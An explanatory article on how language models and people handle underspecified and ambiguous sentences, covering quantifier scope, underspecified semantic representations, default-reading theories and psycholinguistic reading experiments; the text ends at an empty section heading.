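# Default readings of underspecified sentences in language models

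## What is an underspecified sentence, and where could a language model show uncertainty about it?

An underspecified sentence is one whose words and grammar don't give a listener everything needed to interpret it. "Danny looked at Andrei with a telescope" could mean that Danny looked through the telescope or that Andrei had it with him. "Don't spend too much" leaves out what the listener should not spend. Speakers constantly produce such sentences and seldom notice, because the situation usually supplies what is missing and a shorter sentence takes less effort.

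Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may have no such situation to draw on. Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024), in *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, report that the models they tested showed little uncertainty when interpreting underspecified sentences. In their example of how this could cause trouble, a user asks a robot assistant, "Can I hang the painting with the cup?" The answer may be yes if the painting shows a cup, but it is no if the user means to use a cup to hang it. An assistant that picks one interpretation without saying so may give bad advice. But it is harder than it seems to establish whether a model has settled on one interpretation, and the answer depends on the kind of sentence and on where in the model one looks.

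### Ambiguity and missing detail

A reading is one complete way of interpreting a sentence. The telescope sentence is ambiguous because it has two distinct readings. "Don't spend too much" has only one, but it leaves out what is being spent. Once the listener knows that the conversation is about cash, there are no readings left to choose between. Wildenburg and colleagues therefore treat underspecification as the broader category, which includes all ambiguous sentences and some that are not ambiguous.

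The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) makes the same distinction with the word "aunt", which has a single meaning that covers both a mother's sister and a father's sister. It is not obvious, however, whether an order for filet mignon has two meanings or one general meaning that covers both raw and cooked meat. A customer who gets it raw in a restaurant will protest that this was not what the order meant, but the same customer at a butcher's counter will not.

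Vagueness is different from ambiguity. "Bald" is vague because some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. "Bat" is ambiguous because it can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and it would be ambiguous even if both meanings were precise.

A default reading is the one a person or model adopts when nothing in the context favours it. Claims about default readings are easiest to test on ambiguous sentences, such as the telescope sentence, because an experimenter can list the readings and measure how a model divides its probability between them. "Don't spend too much" has no fixed list of readings, since the missing item might be money, time or something else, and a model that never fills it in has not chosen a reading.

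### Egg's four types

Experiments on language models have used a classification from linguistics. *Semantic underspecification* (Egg, 2009) sorts ambiguous expressions by whether all the readings contain the same word meanings and whether all the readings share a single syntactic structure (one way of grouping the words into phrases).

| Type | Same word meanings? | Same syntactic structure? | Example | Readings |
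|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Every woman loves a man | Each loves a man of her own, or all love the same man |
| 2 | Yes | No | Max strangled the man with the tie | The victim wore the tie, or Max used it as the weapon |
| 3 | No | Yes | Max abhors school | Max hates the building, the institution or the teaching |
| 4 | No | No | We saw her duck | We saw her bird, or saw her lower her head |

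In "Every woman loves a man", the difference lies in quantifier scope, the order in which "every" and "a" apply. Logical notation makes it visible:

∀x (woman(x) → ∃y (man(y) ∧ love(x, y)))

∃y (man(y) ∧ ∀x (woman(x) → love(x, y)))

In the upper formula, the man is chosen after the woman, so he can vary from woman to woman. In the lower formula, the man is chosen first and is the same for every woman. Both formulas have the same parts. Underspecified representations leave several readings open in one description without listing them, and most formal work on them deals with sentences of this type.

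The meanings of the strangling and telescope sentences depend on how the words are grouped. In the strangling sentence, the tie belongs to the victim if "the man with the tie" is one phrase, and it is the weapon if "with the tie" attaches to the verb. In "Max abhors school", the grouping stays the same and only the sense of "school" changes. Egg's classification of words with unrelated meanings is inconsistent. His 2009 text discusses "jumper", a garment or an electrical part, under type 3, while a shorter version of the article assigns such words to type 4. The discrepancy has had little effect on the experiments, because Wildenburg and colleagues left type 4 out of DUST, their dataset of underspecified sentences.

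"Don't spend too much" fits Egg's scheme awkwardly, since Egg was classifying ambiguities. Type 3 includes a small group that Egg calls missing information, but Egg meant messages that a hearer could not fully decode because of a problem in production, transmission or reception. *Investigations into Semantic Underspecification in Language Models* (Wildenburg, 2023) widened the group to include sentences that leave out details. A model's score on type 3 as a whole can therefore combine results for ambiguous sentences with results for merely incomplete ones.

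### How a model assigns probabilities

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In a toy example with a vocabulary of four words, Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives the probabilities after "So long and thanks for" as 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To produce text, a program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

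The output depends heavily on how the program picks each token. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt leads to the same text every time. Under sampling, it draws at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. In the toy example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95.

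Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text. Because every extra token makes that product smaller, researchers usually report perplexity, which corrects for the number of tokens n:

perplexity(w₁…wₙ) = P(w₁…wₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives each token of a text a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, however long the text is. A lower perplexity means that the model gives the tokens higher probabilities on average. Jurafsky and Martin caution that perplexities are not strictly comparable between models that split text into tokens differently.

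Perplexity does not measure how many readings a sentence has. The telescope sentence may have a low perplexity because its words are predictable, whether or not anything in the model represents the fact that it has two readings. An experimenter can study the readings by adding a continuation that favours one of them, such as "Andrei put the telescope back in its case", and comparing its perplexity with that of a continuation favouring the other. This comparison is imperfect because the probabilities also depend on how common the words in each continuation are.

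The probabilities mean different things in different models. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large collection of text. It may treat an instruction as a passage to complete, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) demonstrates with a small Ministral model. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, usually in two steps. In instruction tuning, the model still learns to predict the next token, but the text is now instructions paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, people usually mark which of two responses they prefer, and training makes the preferred kind more probable.

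When a base model gives a continuation a probability of 60 percent, that figure estimates how often similar text continues that way. In a post-trained model, the figure also reflects which answers people preferred. They may have favoured a direct answer over a hedged one even when the direct answer rested on a guess about the speaker's meaning.

### Activations, probabilities and words

Uncertainty about the telescope sentence could appear in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes layer by layer between prompt and prediction. Researchers look for it there by training a small classifier to recover some property of the sentence from those numbers. It could also appear in the probabilities the model assigns to continuations, in the variety of repeated samples, or in the words of an answer, such as "it could be either man" or a clarifying question. A model can show uncertainty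 in one of these places but not in another. Wildenburg's thesis examined all of them, using classifiers, perplexity and prompts.

A worked example shows how. Suppose one model gives 60 percent of its probability to the reading on which Danny looked through the telescope and 40 percent to the reading on which Andrei had it, while another model splits its probability 90 to 10. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread:

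H = −Σ p log₂ p

With two readings, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when one reading has all the probability, to 1 bit, when both are equally likely. The 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and the 90/10 split has 0.47 bits. But if both models always give their most likely answer, both will answer that Danny used the telescope, and they will look equally certain.

Repeated sampling reveals the difference. The chance that ten independent samples all follow the favoured reading is about 35 percent for the 90/10 model and well under 1 percent for the 60/40 model. The temperature has to stay at 1. If a single token decides between the readings, a temperature of 0.5 turns 60/40 into about 69/31 and 90/10 into about 99/1, so the samples understate the uncertainty in the original probabilities. The experimenter also has to group answers by meaning before computing the entropy, because "Danny used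 the telescope" and "Danny was looking through it" are different strings with the same reading.

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, found that greedy decoding can also mask a model's uncertainty about questions of fact. They asked Google's Gemma 3 27B who voiced Gomez in the Addams Family cartoons. The model always gave the correct name, John Astin, under greedy decoding, but sometimes gave Ted Cassidy under sampling. Across the models they compared, the variation among repeated answers to the same question predicted errors better with sampling than with deterministic decoding.

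Conversely, a model can express uncertainty in words but not in its output probabilities. If it answers "the sentence is ambiguous" in every sample, its answers have almost no entropy. The same model might then translate the sentence with Danny holding the telescope every time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that post-trained models could describe a probability distribution in words but failed to reproduce it in repeated samples. Base models did not sample reliably either. A model's statement that two readings are equally likely is therefore poor evidence that its outputs would divide equally between them.

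A property that researchers can read from a model's activations may have little effect on its output. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found an orderly trace, in a Llama model's activations, of how uncertain its next prediction was. Pushing the activations along that trace hardly changed the uncertainty of the output. The model could also report whether someone else had supplied the opening words of its answer, but this report relied on activity outside the parts that tracked surprise and entropy. The experiments tested how a model recognizes its own text, not how it handles ambiguous sentences, but they make it unsafe to assume that a model's verbal reports and output probabilities draw on the same internal information.

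### Calibration, and uncertainty about meaning or fact

Calibration is how closely stated or implied probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain. A model with a 60/40 split over the telescope readings is well calibrated if people who use such sentences in such circumstances mean the favoured reading 60 percent of the time. If the model always answers with that reading, it will be wrong four times out of ten. A calibrated model with a 90/10 split that also always answers with its favoured reading will be wrong one time out of ten, but its answers will sound the same.

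By this standard, high certainty is sometimes justified. "Danny ate the soup with a spoon" is grammatically ambiguous in the same way as the telescope sentence, but a model that gives nearly all its probability to the spoon as an instrument is probably right about what speakers mean. Checking calibration requires knowing what speakers meant, and there is no such fact for an invented test sentence with no speaker or context.

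Uncertainty about what a speaker meant is also different from lack of knowledge about the world. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) calls the first denotational and the second epistemic, and says ambiguous questions make calibration harder because either or both may be present. In an example from Taparia and colleagues, Gemma 3 was asked "What was Walter Matthau's first movie?" and consistently answered "The Gangster", while the dataset's answer was "The Kentuckian". The model may have lacked the fact, or the mismatch may come from "first movie", which could mean Matthau's first credited role or his earliest appearance on screen. A model may also know the answer and still produce several valid responses because the question is ambiguous, as *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes. More training data can supply missing facts about a film career, but the model has to ask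 to find out which man had the telescope on a particular occasion.

The two are difficult to separate in practice. To measure what they call input ambiguity, Taparia and colleagues had another model write five paraphrases of each question, collected one answer to each paraphrase, and computed the entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning. This detects sensitivity to wording, but a model with one firm default reading could give the same answer to all five paraphrases of a very ambiguous question and score zero, as it could for a clear question.

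## What do theories of underspecification predict?

Theories of underspecification arose in response to the large number of readings an ambiguous sentence can have. In 1970 the logician Richard Montague proposed that a grammar translates every sentence into an unambiguous formal language, so an ambiguous sentence needs a separate formula for each reading. "Every woman loves a man" needs only two, but the number grows quickly as a sentence gains quantifiers, which are words and phrases such as "every", "most" and "a few". If n quantifiers can apply in any order, there are n! possible orders, which is 6 for three quantifiers and 120 for five.

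Hobbs, in *An Improper Treatment of Quantification in Ordinary English*, discussed a sentence with five quantifiers, about most politicians in most democratic countries fooling most people on almost every issue most of the time. The quantifiers can be ordered in 120 ways, and for any two orders, some possible situation makes one true and the other false. People clearly don't run through all of them, yet they understand the sentence. Hobbs drew a stronger conclusion, that "a single quantifier scoping is never chosen". A reader can understand the point about politicians without deciding whether they fool the same people on each issue.

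Many sentences have fewer readings than n! suggests. Hobbs and Shieber showed in *An Algorithm for Generating Quantifier Scopings* that "Every representative of a company saw most samples" has five readings, not six. In the missing reading, "every representative" would apply first, then "most samples", then "a company", so the company could vary from sample to sample. But "a company" helps determine who the representatives are, so it cannot depend on samples that come into play only once the representatives are known. The same reasoning leaves only 42 of the 120 orders for "Some representative of every department in most companies saw a few samples of each ..."

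Forty-two readings is still far more than anyone seems to consider. Poesio, in *Semantic Ambiguity and Perceived Ambiguity*, called this the Combinatorial Explosion Puzzle and gave a longer sentence about fooling voters that would have hundreds of thousands of readings if every order counted. He added that a computer's main difficulty was choosing among so many readings when most were plausible.

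### The Underspecification Hypothesis

Poesio's Underspecification Hypothesis holds that people represent ambiguity implicitly, by leaving some aspects of a sentence's meaning unresolved. A hearer builds one mental representation of the sentence and does not have to list the readings it allows.

The hypothesis depends on a distinction between semantic ambiguity and perceived ambiguity. A sentence is semantically ambiguous if the grammar gives it more than one meaning, which is true of most sentences. It is perceived as ambiguous only if a particular hearer arrives at more than one interpretation, which happens much less often. Poesio's evidence that this does happen includes jokes. "The first thing that strikes a stranger in New York is a big car" is funny only to someone who holds both senses of "strikes" in mind at once. So a solution to the puzzle has to explain why people produce few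 interpretations, while allowing that they sometimes produce two.

An open representation differs from an "or" statement. Someone who says "They saw her duck" has either the bird or the movement in mind, and is not claiming that they saw one or the other. Poesio called confusing the two the disjunction fallacy. He repeated a joke from an earlier paper that if ambiguous questions worked that way, the answer to "Does the butcher have kidneys?" would always be yes. In his own theory, an ambiguous sentence stands for an unweighted set of meanings, so nothing in the set makes one meaning more likely than another.

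Ruth Kempson and Annabel Cormack hoped to avoid the puzzle by denying that sentences like "Every kid climbed a tree" are ambiguous. They argued that this sentence has only the weaker meaning, that each kid climbed some tree or other. That meaning is still true if all the kids climbed the same tree, so the one-tree situation could be a special case rather than a second reading. Poesio objected that the strategy fails for "Few students know many languages", because no reading of that sentence both follows from all the others and gets its truth conditions right. Negation is also a problem, because denying a weaker claim makes a stronger statement than denying a stronger one.

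### Building a representation of "Every child climbed a tree"

Minimal Recursion Semantics (MRS) is one of several formalisms for writing open representations. Copestake, Flickinger and colleagues (*Minimal Recursion Semantics*, 2005) designed it for programs that parse, generate and translate sentences. These programs often don't need to settle quantifier scope, since it usually makes no difference to a translation. MRS breaks a sentence into small labeled pieces and leaves some of the slots for those pieces unfilled.

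"Every child climbed a tree" has five pieces. A quantifier has one slot for its restriction, which fixes what it ranges over, and one for its body, which is what the sentence asserts about those things.

| Label | Piece | Slots |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | every(x, h2, h3) | h2 (restriction), h3 (body) |
| h4 | child(x) | none |
| h5 | a(y, h6, h7) | h6 (restriction), h7 (body) |
| h8 | tree(y) | none |
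| h9 | climb(x, y) | none |

There is also a slot h0 for whichever piece ends up on top. Three ordering constraints limit how the pieces can fit together:

h0 =q h9

h2 =q h4

h6 =q h8

The symbol =q means "equal, except that quantifiers may come in between". The constraint h2 =q h4 therefore requires "child" to fill the restriction of "every", either directly or at the bottom of a chain of quantifiers, each in the body of the one above it. The top constraint relates "climb" to the whole sentence in the same way. These five pieces and three constraints are the complete underspecified representation, and a program can store it and pass it on as it stands.

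To derive the readings, a program has to fill every slot with exactly one piece. If "a" came between "every" and "child", it would be inside the restriction of "every", and the y in climb(x, y) would be outside its scope and not bound by any quantifier. The same problem arises if "every" comes between "a" and "tree". So "child" must fill h2 directly, and "tree" must fill h6.

That leaves three slots (h0, h3 and h7) and three pieces ("every", "a" and "climb"). Four of the six ways to match them would put a quantifier inside itself, either directly or through the other quantifier, so only two remain.

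If "every" goes on top, "a" fills its body and "climb" fills the body of "a":

every(x, child(x), a(y, tree(y), climb(x, y)))

∀x (child(x) → ∃y (tree(y) ∧ climb(x, y)))

Each child climbed a tree, and the trees may differ. *Quantifier Scope Ambiguities* calls this reading direct scope, because the quantifiers apply in the order they appear in the sentence.

If "a" goes on top, "every" fills its body and "climb" fills the body of "every":

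a(y, tree(y), every(x, child(x), climb(x, y)))

∃y (tree(y) ∧ ∀x (child(x) → climb(x, y)))

There is one tree that all the children climbed. This is inverse scope.

The saving is small here but grows as sentences get longer. Copestake and colleagues work through "Every dog probably chases some white cat", which has six readings because "probably" can also take different positions. Including "probably" adds only one piece to the description but triples the number of readings.

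Minimal Recursion Semantics (MRS) is a language for describing formulas in an ordinary logic, and Copestake and colleagues state that it is not in itself a semantic theory. It determines which formulas a sentence allows but does not rank them, so it favours neither direct nor inverse scope.

A hearer can also add information about scope one piece at a time, as Hobbs showed with "Three women had a baby". His representation of the sentence initially leaves open whether there was one baby or several. The hearer knows that a baby has only one mother, so the three women must have had at least three babies, and the baby must vary with the woman. The hearer adds that dependency to the representation without changing the rest of it or comparing a list of readings.

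### Presumptive meanings and default semantics

A different tradition starts from the observation that hearers often jump to an interpretation that the words do not strictly require. The linguist Stephen Levinson calls such interpretations presumptive meanings. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics* explains, he derives them from three rules of thumb that speakers and hearers share:

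- What the speaker did not say is not so. "Many people liked the novel" suggests that not everyone did, since the speaker could have said "all".
- A simple expression describes a stereotypical case. A "tea cup" is a cup for drinking tea, although the words could also describe a cup for storing tea leaves.
- An abnormal expression signals an abnormal situation.

Presumptive meanings do not depend on a particular conversation, but further information can cancel them. For example, a speaker can say "Many, and possibly all, people liked the novel" without contradiction. Stereotypes are harder to cancel. A customer who asks for three tea cups and then explains that they are for storing tea leaves will sound odd.

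Levinson also holds that these meanings arise locally, as soon as the hearer reaches the word that triggers them, so "many" already means "many but not all" before the sentence ends. This part of his account conflicts most directly with the Underspecification Hypothesis, because hearers who enrich each word as it arrives need never hold the whole sentence in a neutral form. But they may have to withdraw local defaults almost at once. In "Five votes are needed to pass the proposal", a hearer who takes "five" to mean "exactly five" must give that up on reaching "needed", because six votes would also do. The encyclopedia entry also reports experiments that cast doubt on the speed of such defaults.

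Kasia Jaszczolt, who wrote the entry, has her own theory, Default Discourse Semantics (originally Default Semantics). In it, a hearer combines information from five sources: the words and grammar of the sentence, the situation, the way people draw inferences, assumptions about society and culture, and knowledge of the world. None of these automatically outranks the others. For example, a mother who tells a child with a cut finger "You are not going to die" mainly means that there is nothing to worry about, so the indirect message outweighs the literal one.

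Hearers consciously infer some parts of a sentence's meaning, but they fill in others automatically, by default. Jaszczolt distinguishes two kinds of default by source. Cognitive defaults come from the way minds direct thoughts at particular things, so a hearer takes "The architect who designed St Paul's cathedral was a genius" to be about Christopher Wren rather than whoever designed it. Social, cultural and world-knowledge defaults come from shared background. They lead a hearer of "The baby cried and the mother picked it up" to assume that the mother is the baby's own.

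Unlike Levinson, Jaszczolt assumes for now that defaults apply to the whole utterance, and she lets them depend on the situation. A default that already takes the situation into account is likely to be what the speaker meant, so a hearer rarely needs to cancel it unless there has been a misunderstanding. Her theory predicts a different default in a different situation, whereas Levinson's predicts the same default until something in the context blocks or cancels it.

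Neither account was built mainly for sentences like the one about Danny, Andrei and the telescope. Levinson's examples mostly concern information that a hearer adds to a sentence, not the choice between two ways of grouping its words. But a default could still arise in the telescope sentence. People generally look through telescopes, so a hearer with no other information might assume that Danny was using the telescope.

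### Open representations with default rules

Several theories combine underspecified meanings with defaults, so they can predict a settled reading for a sentence whose meaning starts out open. Nicholas Asher and Alex Lascarides's Segmented Discourse Representation Theory starts from underspecified sentence meanings and adds rules about what normally follows from what. Under these rules, "You pushed me and I fell" normally means that the push caused the fall. In *Pragmatics and word meaning*, Lascarides and Copestake, the latter of whom also worked on an underspecified representation, use generalisations about words to supply parts of a logical form that later information can overturn.

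Poesio also combined underspecification with default rules. The Underspecification Hypothesis explains how a hearer can avoid listing all the readings at the outset, but it does not rule out the hearer generating them all afterwards. Poesio therefore added rules from default logic, which allow a conclusion as long as nothing known contradicts it. His example is "Kermit croaked", in which Kermit either made a noise or died. One rule favours the noise for frogs, and another favours death for beings that are like humans. Kermit is both, so the rules conflict and the hearer ends up with two interpretations, which is how Poesio's theory defines perceiving an ambiguity. If only the frog rule applied, the hearer would settle on the noise without noticing any ambiguity.

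For quantifiers, Poesio used the linguist Georgette Ioup's principle that the subject of a sentence takes scope over the other noun phrases by default. In "Every child climbed a tree", this favours the reading on which each child may have climbed a different tree. He admitted that the principle did not fit another part of his theory, the Anti-Random Hypothesis, which allows only interpretations that the context suggests, because he had stated the principle as applying in every context. He referred to his earlier proposal that scope rules apply only after the hearer has worked out which group of things a quantifier ranges over.

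Poesio required that a hearer eventually resolve this kind of ambiguity. He treated this as a condition on successful conversation, so a hearer can fail to meet it, but an interpretation that stays open is then defective. Hobbs claimed almost the opposite, that people never settle on a complete scoping. Both nevertheless rely on representations that leave the reading open. Hobbs was not opposed to preferences among readings, and he and Shieber listed some that a practical program might use, including that "each" usually takes scope over "some" and that quantifiers at the same level of the sentence tend to apply from left to right.

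### From open representations to equal probabilities

Wildenburg and colleagues argued that a language model given an underspecified sentence should ideally assign roughly equal perplexity to continuations such as "That is, Danny had a telescope" and "That is, Andrei had a telescope". They compared how strongly models preferred one continuation over the other, and wrote that the models' low uncertainty was "contrary to what theoretical accounts of underspecification would predict".

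An open representation does not imply this. The probability of a continuation c after a sentence s depends on how likely each reading r is, and on how likely the continuation is on that reading:

P(c | s) = Σ P(r | s) × P(c | s, r), summed over the readings r

An underspecified representation determines which readings appear in the sum, but not the probability of each reading, P(r | s). Suppose each continuation about the telescope has a probability of 0.02 under the reading it fits and 0 under the other. If the two readings are equally likely, each continuation has an overall probability of 0.01. If the reading on which Danny used the telescope has a probability of 0.9, the continuation about Danny has an overall probability of 0.018 and the one about Andrei 0.002. The sentence has the same underspecified representation in both cases.

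The prediction of equal perplexity therefore requires the further assumption that the readings are equally likely and that each continuation is equally likely on its own reading. This assumption comes from Wildenburg and colleagues, who describe the two continuations as "equally plausible". Neither Poesio nor Hobbs makes it, and it is not part of MRS.

Wildenburg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may have default readings, such as taking a pronoun to refer to the first person mentioned. They suggest that the effects of these defaults should cancel out because the experiment includes both readings of each sentence. But they measure the absolute difference between the two perplexities, which does not show which continuation had the lower perplexity. Suppose that one default gives a sentence perplexities of 12 and 20, and another default gives a second sentence 20 and 12.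 The signed differences are −8 and +8, which average zero, but the absolute differences are both 8, so the effects do not cancel out.

Their experiment also relies on a weaker prediction, that the gap between continuations should be smaller after an underspecified sentence than after a version that states who had the telescope. This follows more plausibly from the theories, because it allows a moderate default. A model that favours one reading by 4 to 1 after the underspecified sentence and by 99 to 1 after the explicit one would satisfy it. The prediction fails only when the default is about as strong as the preference after an explicit statement. Even then, the model may not be at fault, because stating the obvious reading would change very little in a sentence like the earlier example of Danny eating soup with a spoon.

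The readings of the telescope sentence describe different situations, but the two scope readings of "Every child climbed a tree" overlap, because if all the children climbed one tree, each of them climbed a tree. "They all climbed the same oak" is therefore compatible with both readings, while "No two of them climbed the same tree" fits only direct scope if there were at least two children. A model with no preference between the readings therefore need not give those continuations equal probabilities.

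Evenly split continuations also don't show that a system has an underspecified representation. A system could produce them by listing both readings of the telescope sentence in full and giving each a probability of one half.

What a default reading says about each theory depends on what the theory claims beyond the existence of open representations.

| Account | If a hearer settles on one reading without help from context |
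|---|---|
| Hobbs | Contradicts his claim, if the reading fixes the order of all the quantifiers |
| Copestake and colleagues | Compatible, since MRS does not rank readings |
| Poesio | Expected where a single default rule applies, but not where rules conflict |
| Levinson | Fits, provided that further information can cancel the reading |
| Jaszczolt | Fits, provided that the reading changes when the situation does |

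Hobbs's claim concerned quantifiers, so a strong default for the telescope sentence would not refute it. Levinson's and Jaszczolt's accounts require both a preferred reading for the isolated sentence and that context can override it. A reading that persisted after the context had ruled it out would therefore count against both accounts. To test for this, an experimenter has to vary the context and check whether the preferred reading changes.

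All of these theories except MRS are about how people understand language, so applying them to a language model requires the further assumption that the model interprets sentences as people do. Wildenburg and colleagues do not always need this assumption, because part of their argument is about how models ought to behave. Their aim that models interpret underspecified sentences "ideally with no biases toward a default reading" is a goal for designers and does not follow from linguistic theory. Poesio had a related goal for a system that helped people plan railway shipments. If a user had been discussing two engines and then said "move the engine to Avon", he wanted the system to recognise the ambiguity and ask which one. The system had to notice when the context left more than one reading possible, but it did not have to treat every possible reading as equally likely.

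## Do people leave underspecified sentences open?

A language model that settles on one reading of an underspecified sentence is unusual only if people do something else. Psychologists have studied this by timing people as they read, asking them questions afterwards and having them choose between continuations. The results are easy to confuse because three different things can be true of someone who has just read "Every kid climbed a tree". They may prefer one reading, for example that there were several trees; they may have left the sentence unresolved, with no view about how many trees there were; or they may not have noticed that it has two readings. Someone can prefer one reading without noticing the other, and someone with no view about the trees may still say "several" when asked.

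### Preferred readings

Kurtzman and MacDonald (1988), in *Interpretation of Quantifier Scope Ambiguities*, gave 24 students pairs of sentences and asked whether the second was compatible with the first. After "Every kid climbed a tree", the second sentence was about "the tree" or "the trees". After "A kid climbed every tree", it was about "the kid" or "the kids". The students saw only one continuation at a time, so the acceptance rates for the two continuations don't have to add up to 100 percent.

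| First sentence | Accepted the singular | Accepted the plural |
|---|---|---|
| "Every ... a", action verb such as "climbed" | 25.0% | 81.3% |
| "Every ... a", perception verb such as "saw" | 62.5% | 72.9% |
| "A ... every", action verb | 87.5% | 14.5% |
| "A ... every", perception verb | 85.4% | 14.5% |

The students preferred several trees in the first case and a single kid in the second. The verb also mattered. Kurtzman and MacDonald suggested that many people can easily see the same thing but less often all act on it.

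These figures measure how many trees people have in mind, which is not quite the same as quantifier scope. Direct scope allows all the kids to have climbed the same tree, so a student with the direct-scope reading could have accepted "The tree was full of apples". With action verbs, students did so in only a quarter of responses. Kurtzman and MacDonald concluded that when a reading allows either one thing or several, people prefer several.

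In the 1988 results, the quantifier that came first in the sentence usually took scope over the other. But *Resolution of Quantifier Scope Ambiguities* (Kurtzman and MacDonald, 1993), which covered three grammatical constructions, found that the order of the phrases had little or no effect. No single structural principle explained people's preferences. Kurtzman and MacDonald suggested that people may briefly consider both readings in parallel and then select the one that best satisfies several principles at once.

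The preference for several trees is fairly stable on average. *Interpreting Quantifier Scope Ambiguity* (Dwivedi, 2013) reports it as 77 percent in Kurtzman and MacDonald's 1993 paper, about 75 percent in a picture experiment by Raffray and Pickering, and 74 percent in Dwivedi's own test. The preference also shifts with recent experience. It fell from 77 to 69 percent when Raffray and Pickering first showed people a picture in which everyone climbed the same thing. Several other studies did not fully replicate a general preference for direct scope.

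Dwivedi thought the results might be mixed because studies had grouped different kinds of sentences together. In her test, 32 people circled whichever of two continuations fitted each sentence better. On average, 74 percent chose the plural continuation, but the share ranged from 20 to 100 percent across sentences. Nearly everyone chose several trees for "Every kid climbed a tree", but only about half chose several diamonds for "Every jeweller appraised a diamond". The two sentences have the same structure, so the difference must come from what people know about climbing trees and appraising diamonds.

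### Reading without resolving

A forced choice shows which reading people prefer when asked, but not whether they had chosen one beforehand. Swets, Desmet and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Underspecification of syntactic ambiguities* by having people read sentences like "The maid of the princess who scratched herself in public was terribly humiliated", where either woman may have done the scratching. If "son" replaces "maid", the sentence is no longer ambiguous, because "himself" must refer to the son and "herself" to the princess.

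Traxler and colleagues had already found that people read the ambiguous version faster than the clear ones. Van Gompel and colleagues found the same with a sentence about a hunter who "killed the dangerous poacher with the rifle", which is ambiguous in the same way as the telescope sentence. People read it faster than a version that replaced the poacher with a leopard, which could not have had the rifle.

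There are two main explanations for why people read ambiguous sentences quickly. They may save time by leaving the ambiguity unresolved. Alternatively, according to the race model, each reader always settles on one reading, whichever is ready first. Nothing later in an ambiguous sentence contradicts that choice, but with a clear sentence some readers will have chosen wrongly and must go back.

Swets and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by changing what readers expected to be asked. They divided 144 students into three groups of 48:

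- One group answered a question about who did the scratching, or its equivalent, after every test sentence.
- Another answered an easy question after every sentence, such as whether anyone was humiliated.
- The third answered easy questions only occasionally.

The groups with easy questions read the words after the pronoun faster in the ambiguous version than in either clear version. The group with questions about the scratching was not clearly faster in the ambiguous version than in the version where the princess scratched herself, and was slower only in the version where the son scratched himself. Swets and colleagues took this as evidence that readers resolve such sentences when their task requires it. But for the groups with easy questions, the crucial advantage of the ambiguous version over the princess version was statistically reliable only in the analysis by sentence, not in the analysis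 by reader.

Answer times give more direct evidence. Readers were slower to answer who did the scratching when the sentence was ambiguous than when it was clear, while ambiguity made no difference to how fast they answered the easy questions. Swets and colleagues argued that if readers had already settled on a reading, they should have answered equally fast. A defender of the race model could reply that readers had settled on one reading but reconsidered when they saw the question. Swets and colleagues called this reasonable but said it had no independent support.

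Later work is divided. In the review *Good enough processing*, Frances (2024) reports that a study of Chinese learners of English replicated both the faster reading of ambiguous sentences and the effect of the questions. In *Understanding underspecification*, Logačev and Vasishth (2016) fitted computational models to the original data. According to Frances, they concluded that underspecification is rare if it happens at all and does not explain most of the wrong answers. In his doctoral thesis, Logačev called the evidence against the race model inconclusive and reported a Turkish reading experiment that counted against strategic underspecification. The slow answers are still hard to explain if every reader has firmly settled on an interpretation, but the experiments don't show how often readers leave a sentence open.

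### Quick guesses about quantifiers

Dwivedi looked for the same task effect in sentences with quantifiers. Her first experiment used 24 sentences for which 93 to 100 percent of people had preferred the plural. Eighty readers saw each one followed by a sentence such as "The trees were in the park" or "The tree was in the park", and nobody asked them about the trees. If they already had several trees in mind, the singular should have slowed them down, but it did not. This fits the idea that they had left the number open, but it also fits Dwivedi's suggestion that they were reading too superficially to connect the two sentences.

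In her second experiment, 48 readers saw the same sentences but then had to say how many trees the kids had climbed. They now took 61 milliseconds longer over the last word of the singular continuation, even after "Every kid climbed that tree", where scope makes no difference. Dwivedi concluded that readers were relying on a quick expectation about the event and had not yet worked out the scope. In a third experiment, 40 readers saw sentences without a strong preference, such as the one about the jeweller. The singular did not slow these readers down, but they took 50 milliseconds longer over the last word after an ambiguous first sentence than after a clear one.

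The readers' answers followed a different pattern from their reading times.

| What the reader had seen | Correct answers, strong plural preference | Correct answers, no strong preference |
|---|---|---|
| "a tree", then "the trees" | 83% | 87% |
| "a tree", then "the tree" | 47% | 42% |
| "those trees", then "the trees" | 94% | 95% |
| "that tree", then "the tree" | 71% | 71% |

The labels use the tree sentence for both experiments. Although reading preferences for the sentences differed greatly between the two experiments, the answers were almost the same. Dwivedi therefore proposed that people first guess quickly from the words and their experience of such events, and analyse the structure only if a question requires it. That analysis favours direct scope.

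Readers wrongly answered "several" more than half the time when the previous sentence had just mentioned "the tree". A default that survives contrary evidence may explain some of these errors, and would be hard to reconcile with either Levinson's or Jaszczolt's theory. Other errors must come from inattention, or from the way "every" suggests many things, because 29 percent of answers were wrong even after "that tree", which was unambiguous. The ambiguity itself accounts for a drop in accuracy of 24 points in one experiment and 29 in the other.

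Readers also spent less time on "a tree" than on "that tree" or "those trees". Frances presents this as a sign that they left the ambiguity unresolved. Dwivedi rejected that interpretation because the difference remained when readers had to answer questions about the trees. She thought "that" and "those" slowed readers because nothing earlier in the text identified the trees.

### Words with related senses

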